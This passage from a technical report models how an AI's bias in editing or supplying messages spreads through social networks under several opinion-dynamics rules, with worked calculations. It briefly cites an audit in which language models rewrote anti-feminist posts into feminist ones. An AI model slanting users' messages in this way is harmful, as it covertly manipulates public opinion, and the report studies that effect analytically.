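The factor is above 1 when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. For a weak AI, this happens when the weight people give their starting opinions is below a threshold slightly under one half.

The proof requires both equal stubbornness and balanced influence. Influence is balanced, for example, among friends who give each other equal weight. It is not balanced in the trio, where Omar receives 1.33 units of attention and gives 1, and it would be badly unbalanced on any platform with celebrities.

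The more general result needs neither condition. Write W for the table of influence weights, Λ for a table with each person's stubbornness on its diagonal, I for the identity matrix, **1** for a column of ones, and C for (I − Λ)W. The long-run opinions are then:

x̃ = (I − mC)⁻¹·[Λx(0) + (1 − m)ν(I − Λ)**1**]

The bracket contains the fixed inputs, people's starting opinions and the AI's neutral point. The inverse in front of it equals I + mC + m²C² + …, where each extra term adds the effect of those inputs passing through one more person. Tsirtsis and colleagues also prove that everyone's distance from this outcome stays within a shrinking bound, which is multiplied in each round by m × (1 − the lowest stubbornness in the population).

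If the AI adds a constant b to every message, then once the average opinion has shifted by D, the messages have shifted by D + b, and people take on a fraction 1 − λ of that. The shift stops growing when D = (1 − λ)(D + b), which gives D = b(1 − λ)/λ. Adding up the pushes one at a time gives the same answer. With λ = 0.3 and b = 0.018, the latest push contributes 0.0126, the one before it 0.0088, the one before that 0.0062, and so on, for a total of 0.042. Older pushes fade because people keep returning to their starting opinions. When λ is zero, pushes never fade, and the total grows until opinions reach the end of the scale.

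### The test case

The table applies these formulas to the test case, in which the average starts at 0.45, the neutral point is 0.9, the pull is 4% and the one-off bias is 0.018. The last column is for a different AI that adds a constant 0.018 to every message.

| Stubbornness λ | Amplification factor | Long-run shift | Final average | Rounds to reach half the shift | Shift with a constant push |
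|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.017 | 0.467 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.038 | 0.488 | 1.7 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.062 | 0.512 | 2.6 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.119 | 0.569 | 4.7 | 0.162 |
| 0.05 | 10.8 | 0.194 | 0.644 | 7.5 | 0.342 |
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 0.359 | 0.809 | 14 | almost to 1 |
| 0 | 25 | 0.450 | 0.900 | 17 | to 1 |

The same AI bias moves the average opinion by about 0.04 when stubbornness is 0.3, by 0.12 when it is 0.1 and by 0.45 when it is zero. The average ends above the midpoint only if stubbornness is below about 0.24. A population with a stubbornness of 0.3 has nearly reached its final average after ten rounds, so running more rounds wouldn't reveal a larger effect. A population with no stubbornness has moved only a third of the way to its final average by then.

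Stubbornness matters so much because the AI supplies only about 0.04 of a person's new opinion in each round. A stubbornness of 0.3 is several times larger than that, so the AI's share of the final opinion is 8.5%. At a stubbornness of 0.1 the AI's share is 26%, and at 0.04 the two influences are almost equal. The AI's share changes fastest when stubbornness is about as small as the AI's pull in each round, which is also when stubbornness would be hardest to measure. If an experiment couldn't distinguish a stubbornness of 0.02 from one of 0.08, the predicted shift could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.30.

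The amplification factor can be misleading on its own. The next table keeps stubbornness at 0.3 and varies the strength of the pull.

| Pull strength | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00045 | 2.33 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.0045 | 2.28 | 0.010 |
| 4% | 0.018 | 2.13 | 0.038 |
| 20% | 0.090 | 1.59 | 0.143 |
| 50% | 0.225 | 1.08 | 0.242 |
| 100% | 0.450 | 0.70 | 0.315 |

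The factor is highest when the AI has the least effect on opinion. It can never exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.33 here, and it approaches that limit only as the bias it multiplies approaches zero. An AI with a strong effect has a low factor because its first pass already moves opinion much of the way to ν. If social influence multiplies an AI's bias by nine, we can infer that people aren't very stubborn, but not whether opinion has moved by 0.3 or by 0.003.

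The effect of low adoption also depends heavily on λ. If a tenth of people use the AI, and they are typical in their opinions and influence, the average pull on the population is 0.4% instead of 4%. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the long-run shift falls from 0.038 to 0.004, which would be hard to detect in any survey. At zero stubbornness, the shift is still 0.45 but takes ten times as long. This difference is probably more relevant to current platforms than the figures for universal adoption, because the detectors found so little AI text in political discussion.

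A modeller can also choose λ implicitly. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common version of the rule that gives a person's starting opinion a weight of 1. If each friend also has a weight of 1, someone with four friends has a stubbornness of 0.2 and someone with 49 friends has 0.02. In the test case, these values give shifts of 0.06 and 0.30. People with more friends may be that much easier to move, but it would be odd to make such a strong assumption just to keep the formula tidy.

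### Unequal influence and unequal stubbornness

If everyone is equally stubborn, unequal influence doesn't change the AI's share of final opinions, because the tracing argument for that share didn't rely on balance. At λ = 0.3, the AI supplies 8.5% of every person's final opinion in any network, with or without celebrities. Unequal influence does change whose starting opinions supply the other 91.5%.

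Suppose the 40% of people who start in favour receive 60% of everybody's attention. The average would rise to 0.52 without the AI and to 0.55 with it, a shift of 0.030. If the people against instead receive 80% of the attention, the average would fall to 0.38 without the AI and to 0.427 with it, a shift of 0.047. With balanced attention, the shift is 0.038. The shift is smaller in the first example because what people hear is already closer to 0.9.

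Tsirtsis and colleagues have a formula for each person's shift in an arbitrary network:

x̃ − x\* = (1 − m)(I − mC)⁻¹(I − Λ)[ν**1** − Wx\*]

x\* contains the long-run opinions without the AI. The final bracket compares the neutral point with what each person would otherwise be hearing, and the inverse spreads the resulting pushes through the network. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that the sign of a person's entry in the bracket determines which way that person moves. This is true when everyone's entry has the same sign, but it isn't guaranteed otherwise, because the pushes that arrive through friends can outweigh a person's own. For example, if someone's friends are slightly enthusiastic but mostly hear sceptics, the AI pushes that person down directly but pushes the friends up, so the person could still end up higher.

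Unequal influence matters more when few people use the AI. If a tenth of people adopt it and they receive half of all attention, the shift at λ = 0.3 is 0.020, about five times the shift with ordinary adopters. A writing assistant popular with journalists and politicians could therefore shift opinions more than one with far more users.

Stubbornness that differs between people is a more serious complication. Xu, Zhu and Guan (2022), in *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics*, show analytically that it affects each person's final opinion, the overall opinion and how long opinions take to settle. The average λ is still enough if everyone hears everyone equally and stubbornness is unrelated to opinion, but not if one side is more stubborn than the other.

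For instance, if the people against have a stubbornness of 0.5 and the people in favour have none, the population's average stubbornness is still 0.3. Without an AI, everyone would drift to 0.25, because only the people against hold on to their initial opinions. The AI raises this to 0.305, a shift of 0.055. If instead the people in favour have a stubbornness of 0.75 and the people against have none, the average opinion would go to 0.75 without the AI, and the AI adds only 0.013. The AI's bias is 0.018 in both populations, but the shift is 3.1 times the bias in the first and 0.7 times in the second. Both shifts are also small compared with the difference that stubbornness makes without any AI, which is the difference between 0.25 and 0.75.

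An average can also hide a group of people who aren't stubborn at all. If they listen only to one another, the DeGroot result applies to them and their opinions move all the way to ν, however stubborn everyone else is.

### Several AIs

People who use different AIs have different invisible neighbours. If users' opinions and influence are similar across AIs, the AIs can be treated as a single AI. That AI's pull is the average of the individual pulls, weighted by each AI's share of users. Its neutral point is the average of the individual neutral points, weighted by each AI's share of users times its pull.

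Suppose half the population in the test case switches to an AI with a neutral point of 0.1 and the same 4% pull. The combined neutral point is then 0.5. The average opinion moves from 0.45 to 0.5 in a population without stubbornness and to 0.454 in one with a stubbornness of 0.3, so the biases almost cancel. But if the second AI has a pull of only 1%, the combined neutral point is 0.74, and the average without stubbornness moves there too. Two AIs with equal numbers of users can therefore have unequal influence. An AI that preserves its users' opinions perfectly only dilutes the other AI's bias, which in a DeGroot population slows the shift in the average without changing where it ends.

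People can keep disagreeing even when the average opinion is stable. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) studies a population in which a few people, who might represent media sources or political parties, never change their opinions. Everyone else meets others at random and moves part of the way towards their opinions. These people's opinions never settle, because each meeting moves them again, but each person's long-run average does settle, at a weighted average of the fixed opinions, with weights that depend on the network. The starting opinions of ordinary people have no effect on these averages.

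In one of their examples, two tightly knit groups are joined by a single link, and each group has one immovable person. With twelve people in total, most ordinary members draw, on average, 90% of their opinion from their own group's immovable person and 10% from the other's. For the two people who form the link, the split is 80% and 20%. In larger groups the separation is almost complete. If the immovable people were replaced by two AIs with opposite leanings, each popular in one community, a DeGroot population could split in much the same way while its average opinion stayed unchanged.

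Acemoglu and colleagues also find the opposite pattern in networks they call highly fluid, where opinions circulate widely long before the immovable people have much influence. Almost everyone in these networks ends up with nearly the same mixture. A weak AI pull favours this outcome because it leaves opinions plenty of time to spread. The outcome seems more likely when people use different AIs on one platform than when they use different platforms.

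### Outside sources and starting opinions that move

Real people also have fixed influences other than AI, such as newspapers and their own experiences. Suppose everyone in the test case gives a tenth of their attention to a newspaper with a constant opinion of 0.2, which they read directly rather than through the AI. With no stubbornness, the average opinion ends at 0.385 instead of 0.9. With a stubbornness of 0.3, it ends at 0.434, compared with 0.403 with the newspaper but no AI.

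The newspaper affects the DeGroot model in roughly the same way as stubbornness, because it is a second fixed influence that competes with the AI. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the newspaper lowers the average but doesn't remove much of the AI's effect. The AI still adds 0.032 to the average, compared with 0.038 without the newspaper.

Out and colleagues analyse outside sources of this kind in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Each person follows one of two sources, whose opinions lie a certain percentage above and below the population's average. For networks in which everyone has the same number of friends, they derive the exact effect on the average. If everyone follows a source 10% above the average and gives it the same weight as their own starting opinion, the average rises by 5%, because the source and the starting opinions each contribute half of the outcome. If 60% of people follow the higher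 source and 40% the lower one, the average rises only a fifth as much, and with an even split it doesn't move. They also prove upper and lower bounds for less regular networks, and their simulations on real and artificial networks give results close to the theory.

Their comparison between sources that do and don't update their opinions is also relevant to AI. In a population of 1,000 with an average opinion of 0.45, a source 10% above the average can raise it by at most 0.0005 if the source listens and updates like everyone else. A source that never updates can have a far larger effect, which doesn't shrink as the population grows. An AI with a fixed neutral point is a source of this second kind, at least until its developer retrains it.

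The paper's most worrying result comes from letting starting opinions change. Out and colleagues divide time into periods, each long enough for opinions to settle. People's opinions at the end of one period become their starting opinions for the next, which might correspond to a new public issue. The sources also adjust their positions relative to the new average. If one source has the larger following, the average rises by the same percentage every period. If everyone follows the source in the example above, the average takes 15 periods to rise from 0.45 to above 0.9. The number of periods doesn't depend on population size, as long as the gap between the two followings stays the same.

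The same thing happens in the test case if people's starting opinions reset this way. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the first period takes the average from 0.45 to 0.488, and everyone then becomes attached to their new opinion. The second period takes it to 0.524, past the midpoint. After eight periods it is at 0.68, about halfway to the neutral point, and it then continues to 0.9 as it would in the DeGroot model, but over periods instead of rounds.

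Stubbornness therefore limits the AI's effect only while people remember and still care about what they originally thought. This limit seems plausible for abortion, where many people keep the same view for decades. It is much less plausible for an issue people first hear about through AI-edited posts, because their original opinion may already include the bias.

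## Models in which people ignore opinions far from their own

In bounded-confidence models, each person has a confidence bound, ε, and takes a message into account only if it differs from their own opinion by at most ε. In averaging models, by contrast, people give a message the same weight however far it is from their own opinion. With a confidence bound, people may therefore ignore a biased message entirely. In averaging models, altering messages linearly also has the same effect as adding an AI node with a fixed opinion, but this equivalence does not hold in bounded-confidence models.

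### The Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant rules

Under the rule of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, everyone moves in each round to the plain average of all the opinions within their bound, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

The influence weights therefore change as opinions move. Guillaume Deffuant and his colleagues proposed a version in which people meet in random pairs. If the opinions xᵢ and xⱼ of persons i and j differ by less than ε, xᵢ moves to xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ), and xⱼ moves the same distance towards xᵢ. With μ = 0.5, both opinions move to the midpoint. If they differ by more than ε, neither moves.

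A bound can produce separate clusters even when influence could at first travel from one end of the group to the other. Suppose six people start at 0.22, 0.26, 0.41, 0.59, 0.74 and 0.78 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.2. The people at 0.41 and 0.59 hear each other, which links the two halves of the group. But the person at 0.41 also hears two people below, and so moves down to 0.37, while the person at 0.59 also hears two people above, and so moves up to 0.63. They are now 0.26 apart and never hear each other again. The group settles in two clusters, at about 0.32 and 0.68.

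A wider bound ε leaves fewer clusters of opinion. In a large population whose opinions start evenly spread from 0 to 1, everyone ends in one cluster once ε reaches about 0.19, according to *The noisy Hegselmann-Krause model for opinion dynamics* (Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García, 2013). Under the Deffuant rule, the threshold is about 0.27, according to *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (Pineda and Buendía, 2014).

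These thresholds depend on opinions starting evenly spread. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2012), in *The role of noise and initial conditions in the asymptotic solution*, found that, for the same bound, some starting distributions encourage consensus and others prevent it. The test case has a starting distribution that prevents it. Its two groups start at 0.25 and 0.75, and without an AI they stay there for any bound below 0.5.

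Pineda and Buendía describe a population with mixed bounds, 0.22 for half the people and 0.1 for the other half. Nearly everyone reaches agreement, although both bounds are well below 0.27. The closed-minded people in the middle hold the open-minded ones there, and the open-minded ones draw in closed-minded people from either side. When bounds differ, opinions may also never settle. *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* (2026) constructs a group of 53 in which two clusters eventually repeat a cycle of 55 rounds, using a variant in which a person's bound determines whom they can influence rather than whom they listen to. In such a case, a long-run shift would have to be an average over the cycle.

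### Why a stronger signal can persuade fewer people

Before anyone modelled chatbots this way, researchers studied sources whose opinions never change. Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, added a group of radicals with a fixed opinion of 0.9 to 50 ordinary people with a confidence bound of 0.2. A charismatic leader is mathematically equivalent to such a group, because the leader's one opinion counts several times. Hegselmann and Krause (2015), in *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders, and other constant signals*, generalised this to any constant signal that reaches only people with opinions fairly close to it. They found that a more intense signal may have less effect.

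A small example, calculated here with the Hegselmann-Krause rule, shows how this happens. Fifteen people start at 0.54 and five at 0.73, with a bound of 0.2 and a constant signal at 0.9. The signal directly influences only the five, who are close enough to influence the fifteen.

- If the signal counts as much as 5 people, the fifteen outweigh it. The five fall to 0.65 in the first round, which puts the signal out of their range, and everyone settles at 0.60.
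- If the signal counts as 20 people, the five rise slightly, to 0.74, and the fifteen rise to 0.59. The fifteen keep following. After five rounds they can hear the signal themselves, and all twenty people end up at 0.9.
- If the signal counts as 40 people, the five jump to 0.80. The fifteen are at 0.59, so they can no longer hear the five, and they stay there permanently.

As the signal gets stronger, it therefore converts nobody, then everybody, then a quarter of the group. It can reach the others only through the five, and a signal that is too strong moves the five so far from the others that the others ignore them.

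Hegselmann found the same pattern when he varied the number of radicals from 1 to 50 and the bound from 0.01 to 0.5. For some bounds, a few radicals converted nobody, a few more suddenly converted everyone, and more still converted fewer. He acknowledged that he had run each combination only once, from a single evenly spaced set of starting opinions, which might hide effects of the uneven spacing in real populations. But the pattern doesn't seem peculiar to his set-up. *Emergence of Polarization in a Sigmoidal Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics* (Brooks, Chodrow and Porter, 2022) cites earlier simulations on networks in which adding immovable individuals also didn't steadily increase the number of people who ended up agreeing with them.

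Pineda and Buendía studied mass media under the Deffuant rule, with random starting opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen person either hears a media message at opinion 1, with probability m, or meets another person. If m is 1, people hear only the media, and the message converts only those who started within the confidence bound ε of it. With ε = 0.3, that is 30% of the population. Others can be converted only if m is below 1, because they must first move closer to the message by talking to other people.

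In simulations with 1,000 people, half of them more open-minded than the rest, Pineda and Buendía counted how often a majority adopted the media's message. When the two groups' bounds were around 0.45 and 0.25, a strong message (m = 0.6) won a majority less often than a weak one (m = 0.1). They attribute this to people near the message converging on it quickly, which splits the population early. With narrower bounds, convergence takes longer, and a stronger message won a majority more often. Whether a message is too strong in these models therefore depends on how quickly people near it move relative to everyone else.

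### A language model as a participant

Li and colleagues built their model on the Hegselmann-Krause rule, with the language model as a constant signal. People who partly rely on the language model consider its opinion only if it is within their bound, and then treat the language model like a very well-connected neighbour. People who fully rely on it simply adopt its opinion. Opinions run from −1 to 1, so distances must be halved for comparison with those in this report. The paper's benchmark bound of 0.4 corresponds to 0.2 in the test case.

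The benchmark has 100 people in a random network and an AI with an opinion of −1. Sixty people ignore the AI, twenty rely on it partly and twenty rely on it fully. The researchers then varied the AI's opinion, the share of people in each group, and the bound beyond which people ignore an opinion. They ran each of the 7,986 resulting combinations 100 times.

They report that the change in average opinion correlates with the AI's opinion but not with the bound or the number of people who use the AI. The number of users can still matter. The combinations they tested include as many AIs with positive opinions as negative ones, so if more users mean a larger rise with a positive AI and a larger fall with a negative one, the two effects roughly cancel in the correlation. The largest changes in their results occurred when about 80% of people relied partly on the AI and had wide bounds.

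Their best-known result is that opinion diversity, measured by the standard deviation of opinions, is 38.6% higher when everyone relies partly on the AI (0.370) than when nobody uses it (0.267). With full reliance, it is 0. But the standard deviation is highest when half the population is at each extreme, so a higher value can just mean that the camps are further apart. In the test case, a node at 0.9 would draw the supporters from 0.75 to 0.9 and leave the opponents at 0.25, which would raise the standard deviation by 30% without adding a new point of view.

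Li and colleagues also tried to counteract an AI at −1 by adding people with fixed opposite, neutral or random opinions, and all three kinds reduced its effect. But they added many such people for a population of 100. In each round they added two with a probability of 0.1, or about 20 over 100 rounds.

In the paper, "stubbornness" means the weight people give to their current opinion, rather than to their initial opinion as in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The researchers acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming that people always say what they believe. The AI never edits what one person says to another, so we can't infer from the results what an "improve" button would do.

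### The AI node and the altered messages compared

In the test case, the two kinds of AI lead to different results once people have a confidence bound. The figures below are new calculations, not results from a published simulation. They use the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.2 and assume everyone can hear everyone. People judge a message by the opinion it appears to express, and they know their own opinion directly. The population is large, so a person's own opinion hardly affects the average unless they hear nobody else.

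The AI node has an opinion of 0.9, and anyone within range gives it 4% of their attention. The other two AIs move every message 4% or 40% of the way to 0.9. Each cell gives the opinion of the people who started against, then that of the people who started in favour.

| Round | AI node at 0.9 | 4% pull on messages | 40% pull on messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
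| 10 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.47 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.25 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.83 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| 22 | 0.25 / 0.84 | 0.64 / 0.84 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| 23 | 0.25 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.25 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.25 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| Long run | 0.25 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.90 |

The opponents ignore the node because its opinion is 0.65 away from theirs, so it influences only people who already lean its way. The average opinion still rises from 0.45 to 0.51, past the midpoint, although the opponents, who make up 60% of people, are as opposed as they were at the start.

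A 4% pull shifts the opponents through the messages they send one another. When one of them writes a message at 0.25, the others read it as 0.276, which is easily close enough to their own opinions to influence them, and they move there. Their next messages start from 0.276, and the AI raises those too. The opponents therefore move steadily towards 0.9 without listening to a supporter or to any message that sounds like one.

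The two clusters start to come within range of each other after 22 rounds. The AI makes the opponents' messages sound more favourable than they are, so the supporters begin listening to the opponents one round before the opponents listen to them. As a result, the supporters' opinion drops from 0.84 to 0.72, and the population's average briefly falls. Everyone agrees by round 24 and then moves to 0.9, so the long-run shift is the same as in the DeGroot model.

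The 40% pull fails because it moves messages too far. A message from an opponent at 0.25 now arrives as 0.51, and the other opponents ignore it. Each opponent is left with only their own opinion, so the whole group does not move. The shift is 0.06, a third of the one-off bias of 0.18. In this model, the AI stops influencing the opponents at any pull above about 31%, because their messages to one another then move by more than 0.2.

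A still stronger pull can backfire. At 50%, an opponent's message arrives as 0.575, which is close enough to the supporters' opinion of 0.75 to influence them. Because opponents outnumber supporters, these messages draw the supporters down to about 0.66. The opponents still don't move, so the population's average falls from 0.45 to 0.41 even though the AI pushes every message towards 0.9.

Stubbornness limits these effects. If everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, the 4% pull moves the clusters only to 0.31 and 0.76, and they never merge. The long-run shift is 0.038, exactly as in the averaging model, because the same pull acts on each cluster separately. People in each cluster start to respond to those in the other only if stubbornness is below about 0.03. The two kinds of AI still differ at a stubbornness of 0.3, where the node shifts the average by only 0.005 because it still reaches nobody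 on the other side.

Whether the strong pull fails depends on what people compare with their own opinion. *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics with Environment and Communication Noise* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) models garbled communication by assuming that people choose whom to listen to based on true opinions, and that noise distorts the messages only afterwards. If we apply that assumption here, opponents keep listening to one another however the AI edits their messages. The 40% pull then merges the clusters within three rounds and takes everyone to 0.9. The assumption seems reasonable for close friends, who roughly know each other's opinions, but strangers on a platform may have only the edited post to judge by.

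### Random noise without any bias

Random noise can also make clusters merge. In *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, Su, Chen and Hong (2015) add a random amount, zero on average, to each person's opinion in every round. They prove that if this amount never exceeds half the confidence bound ε, then with probability 1 all opinions eventually come within ε of one another and stay there. In one of their simulations, with 20 people and ε = 0.2, three clusters formed without noise, but only one formed with noise of at most 0.02.

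The noise makes the clusters drift until two come within range of each other and merge. Noise of this size can't separate them again, because people in the same cluster all average to the same point, and random changes of up to ε/2 leave them at most ε apart. Larger noise can break a cluster up, and for bounds up to a third, Su and colleagues prove that lasting agreement is then impossible. In a follow-up, *Noise-based control of opinion dynamics*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2018) show that adding noise to just one person is enough to merge the clusters, and that the limit on the noise is then ε rather than ε/2.

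The effect of noise also depends on how far it moves opinions. Pineda and colleagues let people occasionally jump to a random new opinion. Small jumps made the clusters wander and merge. When people could jump anywhere on the scale, small extra clusters appeared at the extremes and between the large ones, and for some bounds the population switched back and forth between one large cluster and two.

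The merging of two camps doesn't show that the AI is biased. Unbiased noise can also shift the average opinion. Su and colleagues prove that the merged opinion keeps wandering and repeatedly reaches both ends of the scale.

The speed at which clusters merge is a better way to tell noise and bias apart. The theorems guarantee that clusters merge in finite time, but this may take extremely long because independent random changes mostly cancel out within a large cluster. With noise of up to 0.02, the two groups in the test case would need roughly 10,000 rounds to meet if there were 100 people, and about a million if there were 10,000. With the 4% pull, they meet in 24 rounds in any large population.

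Those estimates are for noise in people's opinions, but an unbiased, careless AI would add noise to their messages. In *Noise and opinion dynamics*, Steiglechner, Keijzer and colleagues (2024) call noise in messages "ambiguity noise" and find that it promotes consensus on the majority's side. If that carries over to the test case, random errors would help the opponents, who are the majority, while the biased AI helps the supporters.

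Agreement is more fragile when people have different bounds. Chen and colleagues show that when the noise is in people's opinions, agreement can withstand noise up to half the bound of the most closed-minded person. When the noise is in messages, making some people more open-minded can break up an agreement.

### Gradual bounds

A sharp bound is a strange piece of psychology. With ε = 0.2, a message 0.199 away has full weight and one 0.201 away has none. Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch (2004), in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*, object that someone's influence is therefore greatest just before it vanishes. They replace the cut-off with a weight that falls smoothly with distance d:

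weight = exp(−(d/u)²)

Here u is the person's uncertainty, which serves as the bound. It also changes during conversations, so talking to someone very certain makes a person more certain.

One simulation had five very certain extremists at each end of a scale from −1 to 1, with 100 moderates between them. The moderates mostly ignored the extremists when their uncertainty was 0.1, and split between the two ends when it was 0.5. At 1.2, nearly all of them went to the same end. So a few extremists can win over a population of very uncertain people, and which side wins can be a matter of chance.

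In the model by Brooks and colleagues, people give less weight to opinions further from their own, and a parameter sets how sharply the weight falls with distance. Increasing the sharpness turns averaging into a rule close to Hegselmann-Krause. The model also includes some people who never change their opinions. When the weight doesn't depend on distance, these people and the network determine the outcome, as in the averaging models. As the weight falls more sharply, other outcomes become possible, including strongly polarised ones, and the outcome starts to depend on people's starting opinions.

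We can use the smooth weight in the test case, with u fixed at 0.2. Without an AI, the two clusters now merge at about 0.41 in under 30 rounds, even though each gives the other a weight of only 0.002 at first. An AI node at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.57 from the supporters and 0.00003 from the opponents, so it draws the supporters away faster than the opponents can attract them. The two groups then stay apart for more than 2,000 rounds. During that time, the node's main effect is to prolong a disagreement that would otherwise have ended.

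Under the smooth rule, the 40% pull no longer fails. A message 0.26 away still has a weight of 0.18, and the opponents receive thousands of such messages from one another. Each has only one opinion of their own to weigh against them, so the opponents move to about 0.51 in the first round and later to 0.9. Whether people would discount an AI's strongest distortions therefore depends on how completely they ignore messages that seem too far from their own view.

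## Models in which people choose between two positions

Some decisions have only two options, such as whether to sign a petition or how to vote in a yes-or-no referendum. In models of these decisions, where an AI can alter a message only by flipping it to the opposite position, the outcome depends mostly on how many people someone consults before choosing. Someone who copies one other person also copies any error in that person's message, but following the majority of three people can correct for a single error.

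### Copying one person

The simplest binary model is the voter rule. In each round, each person randomly picks one of the people they hear and adopts the position in that person's message. Under the k-majority rule, each person randomly picks k of the people they hear and adopts the position that most of those k messages express, tossing a coin if there is a tie. The voter rule is the case k = 1.

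*Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models* (Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues, 2020) analyses both rules with the same one-sided errors as in the binary test case, where p is the flip probability. The researchers were modelling an attacker who tampers with a computer network, but the mathematics also applies to an AI that misreports one side.

Under the voter rule, a person is against at the end of a round only if they picked someone who was against and the message arrived intact. The share of people against is therefore multiplied by 1 − p in every round:

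share against after t rounds = (1 − p)ᵗ × starting share

In the binary test case, 60% of people start against and p is 2%. The share against falls to 58.8% after one round, drops below half in the tenth, and eventually reaches zero. Cruciani and colleagues prove that when people copy one another, any majority against is lost this way, however small p is. The number of rounds this takes depends on p but not on the size of the population.

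This matches the DeGroot result because flipping 2% of "against" messages has the same effect, on average, as moving every message 2% of the way towards a neutral point of 1. A one-off bias of 0.012 becomes a long-run shift of 0.6, an amplification factor of 50. Stubbornness limits the shift here too. If people return to their starting position with probability λ in each round and otherwise copy someone, the share against falls only from 60% to 57.3% when λ = 0.3. A majority remains against if λ is above about 0.09.

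### Why a majority of three can resist

Under the majority-of-three rule, errors have to coincide to matter. Let r be the share of people against, so that a randomly chosen message arrives as "against" with probability y = (1 − p)r. A person ends up against if at least two of three messages arrive that way, which has this probability:

3y²(1 − y) + y³ = 3y² − 2y³

For the majority to last, r has to reproduce itself from one round to the next. Since r = y/(1 − p), this means that 3y² − 2y³ = y/(1 − p). Dividing both sides by y gives:

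3y − 2y² = 1/(1 − p)

The left side is largest at y = 3/4, where it equals 9/8. If p is above 1/9, the right side is greater than 9/8, so no level of opposition can last. Cruciani and colleagues derive the same threshold of 1/9, or about 11%, and prove that the change there is abrupt. When everyone starts against and p is above 1/9, the majority against is gone within a constant number of rounds. If p is below 1/9, that majority almost certainly lasts for a number of rounds that grows faster than any power of the population size.

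Below the threshold, the equation has two solutions. The lower one is a tipping point, and the higher one is the level at which opposition settles if it starts above the tipping point. With p = 2%, the solutions are 53.2% and 99.87%. The 60% majority in the test case is above the tipping point, so it grows even though the AI works against it in every round.

The table shows the percentage of people against in a large population where everyone can hear everyone.

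| Round | Copying, p = 2% | Majority of three, p = 2% | Majority of three, p = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 58.8 | 63.1 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 54.2 | 88.6 | 55.1 |
| 10 | 49.0 | 99.9 | 29.1 |
| 15 | 44.3 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 21.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The majority-of-three rule fails when p is 6%, even though that is well below 1/9, because a 60% majority is easier to overturn than unanimity. The tipping point reaches 60% when p is about 5.5%. Once opposition falls below the tipping point, it collapses much faster than it would under copying, because the rule now magnifies the majority on the other side.

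The amplification factor changes just as abruptly. Without an AI, a 60% majority would grow to 100% under the majority-of-three rule. With p = 2%, the AI leaves 0.13% of people in favour, and the factor is about 0.1. With p = 6%, it leaves everyone in favour, and the factor is 28, compared with 17 for copying at the same p. The majority-of-three rule can therefore almost eliminate a small bias but amplify a slightly larger one more than copying does.

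Cruciani and colleagues show that the threshold rises from 1/9 towards 1/2 as k, the number of people consulted, grows. The next table gives the approximate flip probability at which "against" loses its majority, calculated from their equation for different starting majorities.

| Starting majority | Copying | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of everyone heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | any | 3.0% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
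| 60% | any | 5.5% | 7.7% | 16.7% |
| 75% | any | 10.2% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| 100% | any | 11.1% | 16.5% | 50% |

A strong bias can overturn a narrow majority even when people consult everyone they hear. If 55% of people are against and 10% of their messages flip, most messages are in favour, so counting more of them doesn't preserve the majority.

In the audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues, gpt-5.6-luna turned 19% of anti-feminist posts into feminist ones, and gemma-3-12b-it turned 61%. Given these thresholds, if everyone used one of these models, a 60% anti-feminist majority would survive under the majority-of-three rule only if people discarded at least 71% of the reversals by gpt-5.6-luna, or 91% of those by gemma-3-12b-it. The binary prediction therefore depends on both the update rule and how often people discard reversals, which the audit didn't measure.

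### Random errors and stubborn people

Errors in both directions do much less damage to a majority than errors in one direction. D'Amore and Ziccardi (2021), in *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise*, found that the majority-of-three rule preserves a majority as long as the noise probability is below 1/3. Their noise replaces a message with a random one, which matches the original half the time, so the limit is equivalent to reversing one message in six. If reversals go in only one direction, a 60% majority can withstand only up to about one in eighteen.

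The abrupt change also occurs under rules other than majority rules. *Phase Transition of a Non-Linear Opinion Dynamics with Noisy Interactions* (2020) proves that a similar threshold exists for a rule under which people can also be undecided. It also shows that random noise in messages is equivalent to adding people who never change their minds, much as a linear AI transformation is equivalent to an invisible neighbour in the averaging models.

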